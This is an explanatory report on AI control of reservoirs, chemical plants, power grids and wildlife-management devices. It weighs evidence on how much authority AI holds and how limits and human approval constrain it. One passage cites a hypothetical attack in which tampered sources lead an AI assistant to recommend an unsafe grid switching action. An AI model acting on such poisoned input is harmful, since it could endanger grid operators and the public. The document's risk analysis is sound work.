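# Whether AI Systems That Manage Ecological and Industrial Infrastructure Create New Safety and Accountability Risks

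## What it means for an AI to manage infrastructure

Infrastructure means the physical systems on which daily life depends, such as power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. It includes managed rivers, forests and fisheries, which people also rely on and intervene in all year round. All of these need constant adjustment. When demand rises in the evening, a storm fills a river or a pump wears out, a person or machine has to respond, for example by opening a valve or closing a gate. The hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment is called operational technology, and for decades most of it has followed rules that engineers wrote. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency finds that organisations are increasingly integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into operational technology to make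 it more efficient and resilient, and warns that this also introduces new risks.

The size of those risks depends heavily on what the AI is allowed to do. The same model can be used in a program that draws a chart for an engineer or in one that opens a floodgate.

One example is a hypothetical reservoir that supplies a city with water, controls floods, generates power and sustains the river ecosystem downstream. These purposes conflict. The city is safest with a full reservoir before a dry summer, but flood control needs empty space before a storm. The turbines earn the most when water runs through them at hours of high demand, but the fish need a steadier flow.

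### The feedback loop and the layers around it

The basic unit of automatic control is the feedback loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a goal, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again. At the reservoir, a gauge reads the water level, a controller computes a gate opening, a motor moves the gate, and the gauge reads the level again. This is a closed loop. In an open loop, the gate would follow a timetable regardless of the water level, and in manual mode a person would control the gate entirely.

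In conventional automatic control, an engineer writes the rule that turns a measurement into a command. For example, the rule might open a gate two centimetres for every centimetre the water is above its target. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the gate's position for any water level before the gate moves.

Loops can also be nested, with a slow loop setting the target level for the season and a fast one moving the gates to hold it. NIST puts the cycle times of such loops at anything from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the equipment into layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, lists typical uses of AI at each layer. The table applies the model to the reservoir.

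| Level | At the reservoir | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Water gauges, gate motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The computer that drives one gate | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and alarms | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and schedules for the whole dam | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
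| 4 and 5: business networks | The water company's offices | Language models and AI agents that help with planning and analysis |

An AI's layer is a poor guide to its influence, though. A release target computed by software in the company's offices may pass down through the nested loops and move the gate, even if that software isn't connected to any motor.

### Machine learning, reinforcement learning and AI agents

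Machine learning replaces the engineer's rule with one that a program derives from data. The simplest example at the reservoir is a forecasting model. Its developers train it on decades of rainfall, snow and river flow data, and it then uses today's readings to estimate how much water will arrive over the next three days.

Reinforcement learning goes a step further and produces commands. A program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the highest total. Four terms describe the set-up: the state is what the program can observe, the action is what it can do, the reward is the score, and the policy is the rule that it ends up with for choosing an action in each state. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, built such a system for Folsom Reservoir in California, which serves the same four purposes as the invented one.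 Their state consists of the volume in storage and the month of the year. The action is how much water to release. The reward at each step *t* is

*r*<sub>t</sub> = *GP*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t</sub>² + *P*<sub>t</sub>

where *GP* is the power generated, *D* is the shortfall in water supply, and *P* is a negative number that applies when the system breaks a requirement, for instance by spilling more than the river below can carry. Squaring the shortfall makes large shortages disproportionately expensive. One month that falls short by 10 units costs 100, while ten months that each fall short by 1 unit cost 10 between them.

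Training took place entirely in simulation, over 30,000 histories of 780 months each. One neural network proposed releases, a second estimated their long-run value, and the program adjusted both as experience accumulated. The result is a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

The reward accounts for the river's health only as a minimum flow, so once that minimum is met, the reward doesn't increase when the fish do better. Since the state contains only storage and month, the policy prescribes the same release for a given storage in January whether the forecast is for drought or a week of rain. Both results follow from what the designers chose to measure, not from a malfunction.

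An AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out actions through other programs. Reinforcement-learning researchers also call their learner an agent, so "learned controller" is a clearer term for it. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes a simple case, in which agents read descriptions of events in a community and turn them into operating targets for the local water network. Because language models are bad at producing exact quantities, the system divides water demand into a few coarse levels and has the model pick one. Other designs are closer to direct control of equipment. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) proposes a language-model agent for the real-time control of city drains, and *MARLIN* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with guidance from a language model to coordinate dozens of dams in simulation.

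### Four degrees of authority

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Four degrees of authority cover most of the distinctions that matter for infrastructure: an AI can monitor, advise, act within fixed limits, or act without them. Fixed limits are constraints outside the AI that it cannot change.

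A hypothetical reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres and now holds 80 million. The river below can carry 5 million a day without flooding anyone. Whatever authority the forecasting model has, it predicts 10 million of inflow over the next three days, but 30 million will arrive, at 10 million a day. Apart from small routine releases, the reservoir must release 10 million within those three days, which takes two full days at the highest safe rate.

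If the AI only monitors, it displays the bad forecast and sounds no alarm. The operators still plan the releases themselves, using rain gauges and the weather service. The forecast does harm only if they have come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety.

If the AI advises, it uses the forecast to recommend keeping the gates shut to save water for the summer, and an operator must agree before anything is done. An operator who agrees but sees the mistake after one day can still release 10 million, which leaves the reservoir exactly full. After two days there is time to release only 5 million, and the other 5 million overflows. Requiring approval therefore gives real protection, but only if somebody examines the advice, and operators may stop doing so over time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed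 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, the operator's job changes from computing releases to approving them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to keep such approvals from becoming meaningless as an open problem.

Suppose the AI moves the gates itself, but the engineers have separately wired in a rule that opens them to 5 million a day once storage reaches 90 million, regardless of the AI's command. Storage reaches 90 million after one day, the gates open, and the reservoir again ends up exactly full. If the engineers had set the threshold at 95 million, the gates would have opened half a day later and 2.5 million would have overflowed. The outcome here depends more on the engineers' choice of threshold than on the quality of the forecast.

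Limits protect only against what they measure. Suppose the model errs the other way and predicts rain that never comes. Releasing 5 million a day for ten days would break no flood rule, but it would take 50 million from the city's supply. Limits also differ in strength. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes how much water to drain in a treatment plant and for how long. The required output format restricts it to those two quantities, which is a fairly strong constraint. The lists of permitted equipment and prohibited actions are weaker because they are text in the model's instructions, which it can fail to follow.

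At the last degree, nothing outside the AI constrains the gates. The AI holds water back as before, but when the rising level shows that the forecast was wrong, it can also release 15 million in a day, three times what the river can carry. Either its original mistake or its correction could therefore cause the flood. A person may still be watching, perhaps with an off switch, but they have to notice the problem and step in.

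The forecasting half of the example has a real counterpart in Brazil. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) cites a finding by Brigatto and colleagues that, over 14 years of data, Brazil's official forecasts of reservoir inflow leaned towards optimism at every horizon from one month to two years. The paper examines how this bias affects decisions about reservoir levels, which power stations to run, and prices. Overestimating inflow threatens shortage more than flood. The case also shows that a forecast with no authority of its own can steer a whole power system if the procedures that use it treat it as given.

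*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) instead classifies AI in critical infrastructure by the role a person plays, and distinguishes four modes. The person may have no routine part in the decision, supervise with the power to override, have to approve each important action, or set the goals and limits within which the AI works. Even the fully automated mode keeps "predefined safety constraints and fallback mechanisms", so it corresponds to acting within limits, and no mode covers an AI that acts without them. The paper also allows one system to run in several modes at once. That seems right for the reservoir too, where an AI might control the turbines within limits and only advise on the floodgates.

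*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents, which would do every task without oversight or control, are not yet in operation. This is only slightly reassuring, because an AI needs far less than full autonomy to run a single gate without limits.

### Safety, security and reliability

Safety, security and reliability have distinct meanings in this field, though people often use them interchangeably in everyday speech. Functional safety means protecting people, property and surroundings from physical harm caused by a malfunctioning system. CISA and its partners define security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi measure one form of it as the volume of water supplied divided by the volume demanded.

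Reliability, safety and security are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. A reservoir that delivers all the water a city requests but floods a campsite with a sudden release is reliable but unsafe. A protective device that closes the intake and cuts off the city's water for an afternoon reduces reliability to preserve safety. An intruder who falsifies the water-level reading has breached security, but nobody is harmed if an independent float switch still opens the gate. Evidence that an AI has raised efficiency or cut shortages therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and an AI can cause physical harm even when nobody has attacked it.

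### The claim, taken apart

The claim that AI in charge of infrastructure creates new safety and accountability risks rests on five premises:

1. AI holds authority over infrastructure.
2. It fails in ways that existing checks miss.
3. Its failures can spread.
4. Supervisors cannot always correct it in time.
5. Existing rules do not settle who answers for the harm.

The first matters most. If nearly all AI in these systems only monitors, its failures, however strange, reach the physical world through people who have other information and can act on it. But a system whose advice operators always follow controls the gates in practice, even if the operators formally have authority over them, so formal authority is not quite the right test.

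The premise about spreading concerns systemic risk, the risk that a disturbance in one part of a system travels through connected parts until the whole system suffers. One badly run reservoir is a local disaster, but when several reservoirs on one river depend on the same faulty forecast, their errors can combine to cause damage along the whole river.

Automated systems without AI can also act too fast for people to supervise. NIST notes that humans may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes, so automatic controllers may be necessary. The premise about supervisors therefore requires evidence that AI removes a chance of correction that people or simpler machines used to have.

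The last premise can hold or fail independently of the others. After an ordinary flood, the dam's owner, the operator on shift, the software supplier and the forecaster could all blame one another. Conversely, the law could hold the dam's owner liable even if an AI failed in a way nobody had seen before.

"New" is also ambiguous. It can mean a kind of failure that conventional controllers do not have. It can also mean a known failure at new speed or scale. In security, for example, MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes an alert of 30 November 2026 in which CISA said that AI tools let attackers strike more organisations faster, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. Or it can mean a new gap in accountability, where the physical event is familiar but the decision behind it no longer clearly belongs to any person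 or body.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A new kind of failure requires new tests, because existing tests were not designed to detect it. A familiar failure that has become faster or more widespread may need only faster and more extensive safeguards. A gap in accountability has to be closed through contracts, regulation and the courts, not better engineering.

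## AI in industrial plants, utilities and public services

The first premise, that AI holds authority over infrastructure, is true of a few industrial plants today, where AI sets valves directly and no person approves each change. On power grids, the best-documented tools suggest actions and leave the decision to people. It is hard to tell how common either arrangement is, because the main industry surveys cover whether operators use AI or would trust it, but not how much authority they have given it.

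### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The most detailed account of direct control by AI is of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the AI.

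The plant had already automated much of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves manually about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. They tried to keep the liquid level in the column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. If the level drifts, product quality can suffer, but holding it steady with extra steam wastes energy. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

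Two conventional methods had failed to automate these valves. The first, PID control, is the standard method in process plants. It adds up corrections for the present gap between the measurement and the set point, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Yokogawa (2022) notes that this method works poorly when there are several outside disturbances at once. The second, advanced process control, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and passes set points down to the PID loops. It works poorly under conditions such as rapid vaporisation and major changes in the composition of the material.

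Yokogawa and JSR began a joint trial in August 2020, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The AI first learned on a simulated copy of the plant, where its mistakes could not affect real operations. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear, they retrained it.

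For the next six months, the AI only advised on the real process. Operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The engineers then let the AI set the valves itself, which it did continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over manually and that all of the column's product met its specification.

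The AI had less freedom than the companies' phrase "autonomous control" suggests. Rule-based limits constrained it, and the plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown system, fire protection system and interlocks (mechanisms that block an operation unless certain conditions hold) active. Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary control at any time. On the scale of four degrees of authority, the AI advised for six months and then acted within fixed limits.

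The operators' power to stop the AI may have been weaker in practice than it looks. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had doubts and could have stopped it themselves, but they asked first. The team adds that operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, which keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level.

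The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. In March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the system, and Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% figure does not apply to the whole plant. The figure also does not show that AI outperforms conventional automation in general. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the company deliberately chose a task that conventional controllers had not solved and did not want to replace them where they worked well. In 2026 Sakura told Yokogawa's user conference that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related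 problems.

All of these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and the latest appeared in coverage the vendor paid for. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the original trial, and the research firm IoT Analytics supported the claim that this was the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Neither the subsidy nor IoT Analytics' support is an independent check of the steam savings or the safety record.

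The company accounts may also conflict on whether the AI model was replaced after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement presents the model as robust because the same one could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. The customer story, however, describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The accounts could both be true if they refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the evidence that a single model can keep working after changes to the plant is weaker than the announcement implies.

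Despite these reservations, the system does seem to have had direct control. Named staff at the customer have described it in detail over several years, and they mention the nervous phone calls, which a purely promotional account would probably have left out. How much we can infer about rare failures from four uneventful years is a separate, statistical question.

### Larger units at Kawasaki and Fadhili

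Other plants have given AI more to control than two valves. ENEOS Corporation, whose group includes ENEOS Materials, runs a different system at its Kawasaki refinery, built with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) announced that this AI had been running a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023. Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system* reports that the system has 363 sensors and 13 controlled elements.

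In January 2024 the refinery extended the approach to an atmospheric distillation unit, the equipment that first separates crude oil into its main fractions. According to ENEOS (2024), the AI tracks 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors. It is meant to keep the process stable when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another or changes the flow rate. The company claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation but gives no headline figure for either. ENEOS's undated web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as being in regular operation.

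The AI at Kawasaki has much more authority than the one at Yokkaichi. The valves affect one another, and the products of a crude unit feed much of the rest of a refinery. ENEOS did not say in its 2024 announcement what limits apply to the AI, whether interlocks can overrule it, or whether a person approves any of its actions. Refineries normally keep emergency shutdown systems separate from process controls, so the omission is weak evidence that protections are missing. But without those details, Kawasaki can't count as evidence that AI control is tightly limited.

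A third deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated AI agents that directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The agents use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the controller on the Yokkaichi column, so they are learned controllers, not language-model agents. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place. The companies introduced the AI in three phases, section by section, until it controlled the core of the process.

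Cook (2025) reports that since installation the plant has used about 5% less power and 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases. These figures also come from the companies involved, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they announced the project in October 2025.

### Advice in the grid control room

AI has a different role in power grids. Transmission system operators, the companies that run the high-voltage network from control rooms, constantly deal with congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. They usually respond with redispatch, which means paying power stations on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and stations on the other side to produce more. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts the cost of congestion management in Germany at €3.3 billion in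 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

A cheaper option is to reroute power by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines connect to each other inside the substations. Engineers have known about this since the 1980s, but the number of possible combinations makes a good one hard to find. For one test grid, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) calculates an upper limit of 2<sup>532</sup> configurations, a number with 161 digits. AI is attractive for this problem because operators cannot search that many configurations by hand.

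The best-documented tool of this kind in use is GridOptions, which the Dutch transmission operator TenneT introduced. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts it among the first AI decision-support tools in any control room and describes such use as still at an early stage. GridOptions gives operators a set of plans for relieving congestion but can't change anything on the grid. The operators decide whether to use one of the plans and carry it out themselves.

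The tool does change who comes up with the options. Previously, operators thought of the possible actions and chose between them.

Evidence of the benefit is limited. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits GridOptions with showing that even simple topology strategies could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. This appears to be an estimate of potential, not a measured reduction on the Dutch grid. The paper also describes transmission operators' use of topology control as minimal. Operational planners at two European transmission operators are testing the MapElites optimiser, which is at an earlier stage.

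Other grid organisations also describe AI as support for human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time information and recommendations for control room staff. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, asked the European Commission for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators "rather than displacing oversight". ENTSO-E's position paper is evidence of the industry's preferences rather than its practice, but those preferences match the known deployments.

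Research on grids goes somewhat further than practice. The AlphaZero study trained an AI to find topology changes on a simulated benchmark grid. It also produced a demonstration for control rooms, in which the AI starts searching once the grid leaves its safe state and then presents several possible remedies with their likely effects. A human operator still makes the final choice.

Good results on a benchmark may also not carry over to a working grid. The AlphaZero study notes that real operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, so an AI that responds to sudden overloads solves only part of their problem. The graph neural network paper reports that reinforcement learning often produces a policy of doing nothing. The default topology is satisfactory most of the time and better ones are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error finds few rewards for acting. Simulated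 results such as these, or MARLIN's on dams, are little evidence of how much authority AI holds over real equipment.

Plants may have moved to direct control sooner than transmission grids partly because they are easier to stop. If the AI at Yokkaichi performs badly, operators can switch it off and go back to adjusting two valves themselves. In the worst case, they can shut down the column, which loses production but leaves the plant safe. Operators of a transmission grid have no comparable fallback, because cutting off the power is the harm they are trying to prevent.

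### What the surveys measure

Individual cases can't show how common direct control is, and the surveys do not settle it either. The most informative survey covers data centres, where cooling is a control problem much like those in a chemical plant. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. The question received 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

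| Decision that respondents would allow AI to make | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling set points | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

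Respondents were much less willing to let AI control equipment than analyse data. Seven in ten would let it analyse sensor data, but fewer than one in three would let it adjust cooling set points, even within ranges set in advance by people. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The drop from 35% to 31% for equipment control is weak evidence of a change, since two random samples of this size could easily differ by four points by chance.

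These answers are hypothetical, so actual use could be higher or lower. Respondents had to assume that the AI was adequately trained, which is often in doubt. The question also did not specify the type of AI, so some people may have pictured a chatbot and others a specialised cooling controller. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots shaped many of the answers. They add that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those with experience are reluctant to share their results for competitive reasons. This makes it hard to compare measured savings or failures in data-centre cooling with the figures from chemical plants.

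Figures for power grids are even weaker. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023 and covered applications that organisations were considering as well as those in use. The published summary highlights five uses: forecasting renewable energy, assessing grid security, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. It does not distinguish between AI that acts and AI that advises.

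More recently, ATA Insights' webinar notice *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids* reported that over 60% of European distribution operators, the companies that run local networks, already use AI in core grid operations. It attributes the figure to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose own report, by Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025), examines how these companies are implementing the EU's AI Act. The 60% figure doesn't show what the AI is allowed to do, so it could include companies that use AI to forecast tomorrow's demand as well as companies that let it operate switches.

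*AI In Grid Operations*, from the market research firm Verdantix, describes AI adoption as accelerating in forecasting, asset management and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. This agrees with the individual cases, but the source is a summary of a commercial report and gives no numbers. None of these sources provides a sound estimate of what share of infrastructure operators let AI act and what share only take its advice.

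### How far the first premise holds

The evidence supports a limited version of the premise. AI does control physical equipment in routine industrial operation, and at Yokkaichi it has reportedly done so for more than four years. At the best-documented plants, it controls one unit or part of one, and older safety systems are there to keep its mistakes from causing an accident. The documented grid tools only give advice. This conclusion covers process plants and power grids, and applying it to waterworks or traffic signals would require separate evidence.

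*SoK*, a survey of the security risks of advanced AI in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "bounded deployment" for systems with deliberately restricted authority, connectivity and potential for damage. The definition includes limited permissions, a way to roll back, and points at which a human must approve. Yokkaichi has limited permissions and a way to roll back, but its operators stopped approving individual actions after six months. Protection there now depends on how good the fixed limits are and on whether someone decides to press stop.

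Thapa and colleagues also argue that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring its safety are maturing. Their main example is a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action to a grid operator after an attacker has tampered with its sources. The example shows how such advice could cause harm, but it is not evidence that any grid has given a language model this role.

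The public record could still understate how much authority AI holds. Companies have little reason to publicise abandoned trials or controllers that caused trouble, and staff who use AI tools without approval do not disclose it. Deployments can also expand beyond their initial scale. At Kawasaki, continuous AI operation began on the crude unit a year after it began on the butadiene unit, and ENEOS plans to install the systems at its other refineries and later sell them to other companies.

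## AI in the monitoring and management of ecosystems

AI in ecosystems is mostly used for monitoring. Software identifies starfish in underwater photographs and processes satellite images of forests, but people usually decide how to respond and carry out the response themselves. The best-documented exception is an Australian device that identifies feral cats and sprays them with poison without human approval. Researchers have also proposed using AI to set fishing quotas and plan protected areas. Few, if any, of these proposals are in use, but they deserve attention because an ecosystem is harder to control than a chemical plant and its managers may not learn of a mistake for years.

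### Monitoring reefs and forests

Crown-of-thorns starfish are native to the Great Barrier Reef and eat its coral. At low densities they don't threaten the reef, but outbreaks can destroy much of its coral. The usual way to look for them is the manta tow, in which a small boat pulls a snorkeller along the reef to record what they see. *Operationalizing the Crown-of-thorns starfish and coral monitoring design plan* (Lawrence, Gladish and colleagues, 2026) describes trials on 18 reefs in early 2025 that compared the manta tow with ReefScan, a camera system whose software recognises starfish and coral, and with tests for starfish DNA in the water.

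The snorkellers found starfish at four reefs, ReefScan's surface camera at six and its deeper camera at eight. The water tests found starfish DNA at all 18. At two-thirds of the reefs, the DNA level implied fewer than three starfish per hectare, too few to need any action. But at several reefs with higher levels, neither the snorkellers nor the cameras found any starfish. Starfish were probably present at those reefs, so even a survey with 630,000 photographs can miss them. The trials don't give a fair ranking of the methods, because the deeper camera followed different tracks and covered only part of most reefs.

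ReefScan makes no management decisions, but its measurements could affect what divers do. The snorkellers consistently estimated more coral than the surface camera did on the same stretches of reef, and scientists are still validating the software. Under the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program*, divers cull until they find fewer than 0.08 starfish per minute on reefs with over 40% coral cover, and fewer than 0.04 on reefs with less. If the programme adopted the camera's estimates and kept this rule, some reefs would be recorded as having less than 40% cover, and divers would spend longer on them to reach the lower threshold.

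*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial satellite monitoring of forests and land use already supports environmental decisions. Someone still has to read an alert about a new clearing and send an inspector to stop the felling. Inspectors who rely on alerts may never hear of a clearing that the software misses.

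### Advice on where to go and how much to catch

The Great Barrier Reef has more than 3,000 reefs, far more than the starfish programme can visit. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority selects 500 priority reefs using survey data and models, including models of how currents carry starfish larvae between reefs. Its crews target 200 to 250 of them each year.

The authority doesn't describe these models as AI, but a learned model could easily do the same job. It would influence which reefs lose their coral without controlling any equipment. It would also influence its own future data, because crews collect data mostly where they cull. Lawrence and colleagues warn that this can bias estimates of where outbreaks occur. They propose yearly surveys of 66 reefs, chosen to represent the whole system rather than to guide the next cull.

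Reinforcement learning could in principle go further and recommend management decisions. Chapman and colleagues list proposals to use it for planning protected areas, setting catch quotas, managing farmland and enforcing environmental rules. In 2022, they described such decision-making as "still primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea". An agency could have started taking advice from such a system since then without much publicity. A binding quota set by one would be harder to keep quiet, because the fishers subject to it would want to know where it came from.

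### The starfish robot

COTSbot is an underwater robot that carries 200 lethal injections for killing crown-of-thorns starfish. The evidence does not support Chapman and colleagues' description of it as a front line of defence against the starfish.

Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built the robot to do a diver's work. According to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*, it navigates the reef without a tether, recognises starfish through its cameras and injects them with bile salts. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that in early trials, researchers watched through those cameras and approved each injection. Later they let the robot inject by itself and only monitored it. The AI at Yokkaichi moved from advising to acting in much the same way.

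But COTSbot didn't go into routine use. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* describes it as a successful proof of concept that was too big and expensive for widespread use and needed an expert to deploy it. QUT then developed a smaller successor, RangerBot. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no video of either robot injecting a starfish and no online mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. This would be weak evidence by itself, because Dunn works for a company that makes a competing drone. However, the official programme's account of its work in 2025–26 mentions only divers, who culled 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater, or about one every 16 minutes. In December 2026, Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* still described control efforts as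 reliant on trained divers.

QUT claims that its robots detect starfish with 99.4% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how often a robot would inject something other than a starfish, which is what a reef manager would most need to know before letting it work unsupervised.

### The cat trap

The mistakes of the Felixer, made by the Australian company Thylation, are much better documented. Conservation staff place this stationary box beside tracks and fences. When its sensors detect a feral cat or fox, it squirts a poison called 1080 onto the animal's fur, and the animal swallows the poison while grooming. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-month test of up to nine devices at a time in an Australian desert park.

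The devices recorded 17,425 passes by animals, people, vehicles and windblown objects. They fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed, about a quarter, and at one of four foxes. They also fired 11 times at the wrong target: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a small native marsupial) and a tumbleweed. They never fired in the 273 passes by people.

The devices fired wrongly on about one in 1,500 of the passes by anything other than a cat or fox, which Pedler and colleagues report as 99.93% specificity. A park manager can use this rate to judge how safe it is for a kangaroo to walk past. The share of shots that were wrong, 11 of 304 or about one in 28, is a better guide to where the poison goes.

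Most of these devices did not use machine learning. The older models follow written rules about an object's size, speed and angle, and staff can choose how strict the rules are. Only the newest model uses an AI camera.

| Version | Share of passing cats fired at | Wrong firings |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, strict rules | 20–23% | 0.41% of kangaroo passes |
| Older models, looser rules | 40–43% | 2.25% of kangaroo passes |
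| Newest model, AI camera | 44% | None recorded |

The AI model may well be better than the older models, but this trial was too small to establish that. The AI model seemed to avoid the trade-off, since it fired at as many cats as the looser rules did without hitting anything else. But it ran for only 601 trap-nights (one trap-night is one device running for one night), while the older models made their 11 errors in 4,723. At the older models' error rate, we would expect about 1.4 errors in 601 trap-nights, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in four.

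Several limits outside the device's software also protect wildlife. The park service allowed only the strict rules for the first 24 months. *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guide to the device, requires a trial in which the device only takes photographs, and prohibits poison if the device misidentifies more than 0.5% of off-target species. Only trained, authorised staff may operate the device. The poison it uses, 1080, also reduces the risk because much Australian wildlife tolerates it well. Pedler and colleagues estimate that a typical female red kangaroo would have to swallow ten doses to reach the level that kills half of such animals. A bilby would have to swallow only one and a half doses to reach the equivalent level, so the device's accuracy matters much more for that species.

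The benefits are less certain than the error rates. Cameras recorded less than half as much cat activity in the treated area as in a neighbouring untreated area, but the trial compared only one area of each kind, and cats could move between them. Of the nine cats with tracking collars that the devices fired at, six died after the first shot and two more died after a later one. Faults kept each model out of action around 15–18% of the time, and the cost per cat was similar to that of hiring a professional shooter.

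The AI version has remained in use. The Northern Territory Government's *Cutting edge technology used in the fight to protect native wildlife* describes twelve units in Tjoritja/West MacDonnell National Park. South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a trial of just over a year in Western Australia's forests, across 2025 and 2026.

The first premise therefore holds for living systems only in a narrow sense. AI does kill animals based on its own identification of them, but each device covers only the ground in front of it, and people decide where to place it. In the documented cases, people still make the decisions about whole populations, such as which reefs to protect, using information from models.

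### Why an ecosystem is harder to control than a plant

A controller needs to know the state of what it controls. Instruments continuously measure the liquid level in the column at Yokkaichi. But four methods of surveying one conspicuous species, used on the same 18 reefs in the same weeks, gave four different results. A controller managing a reef, and anyone checking its work, would therefore be relying on a guess about the reef's state.

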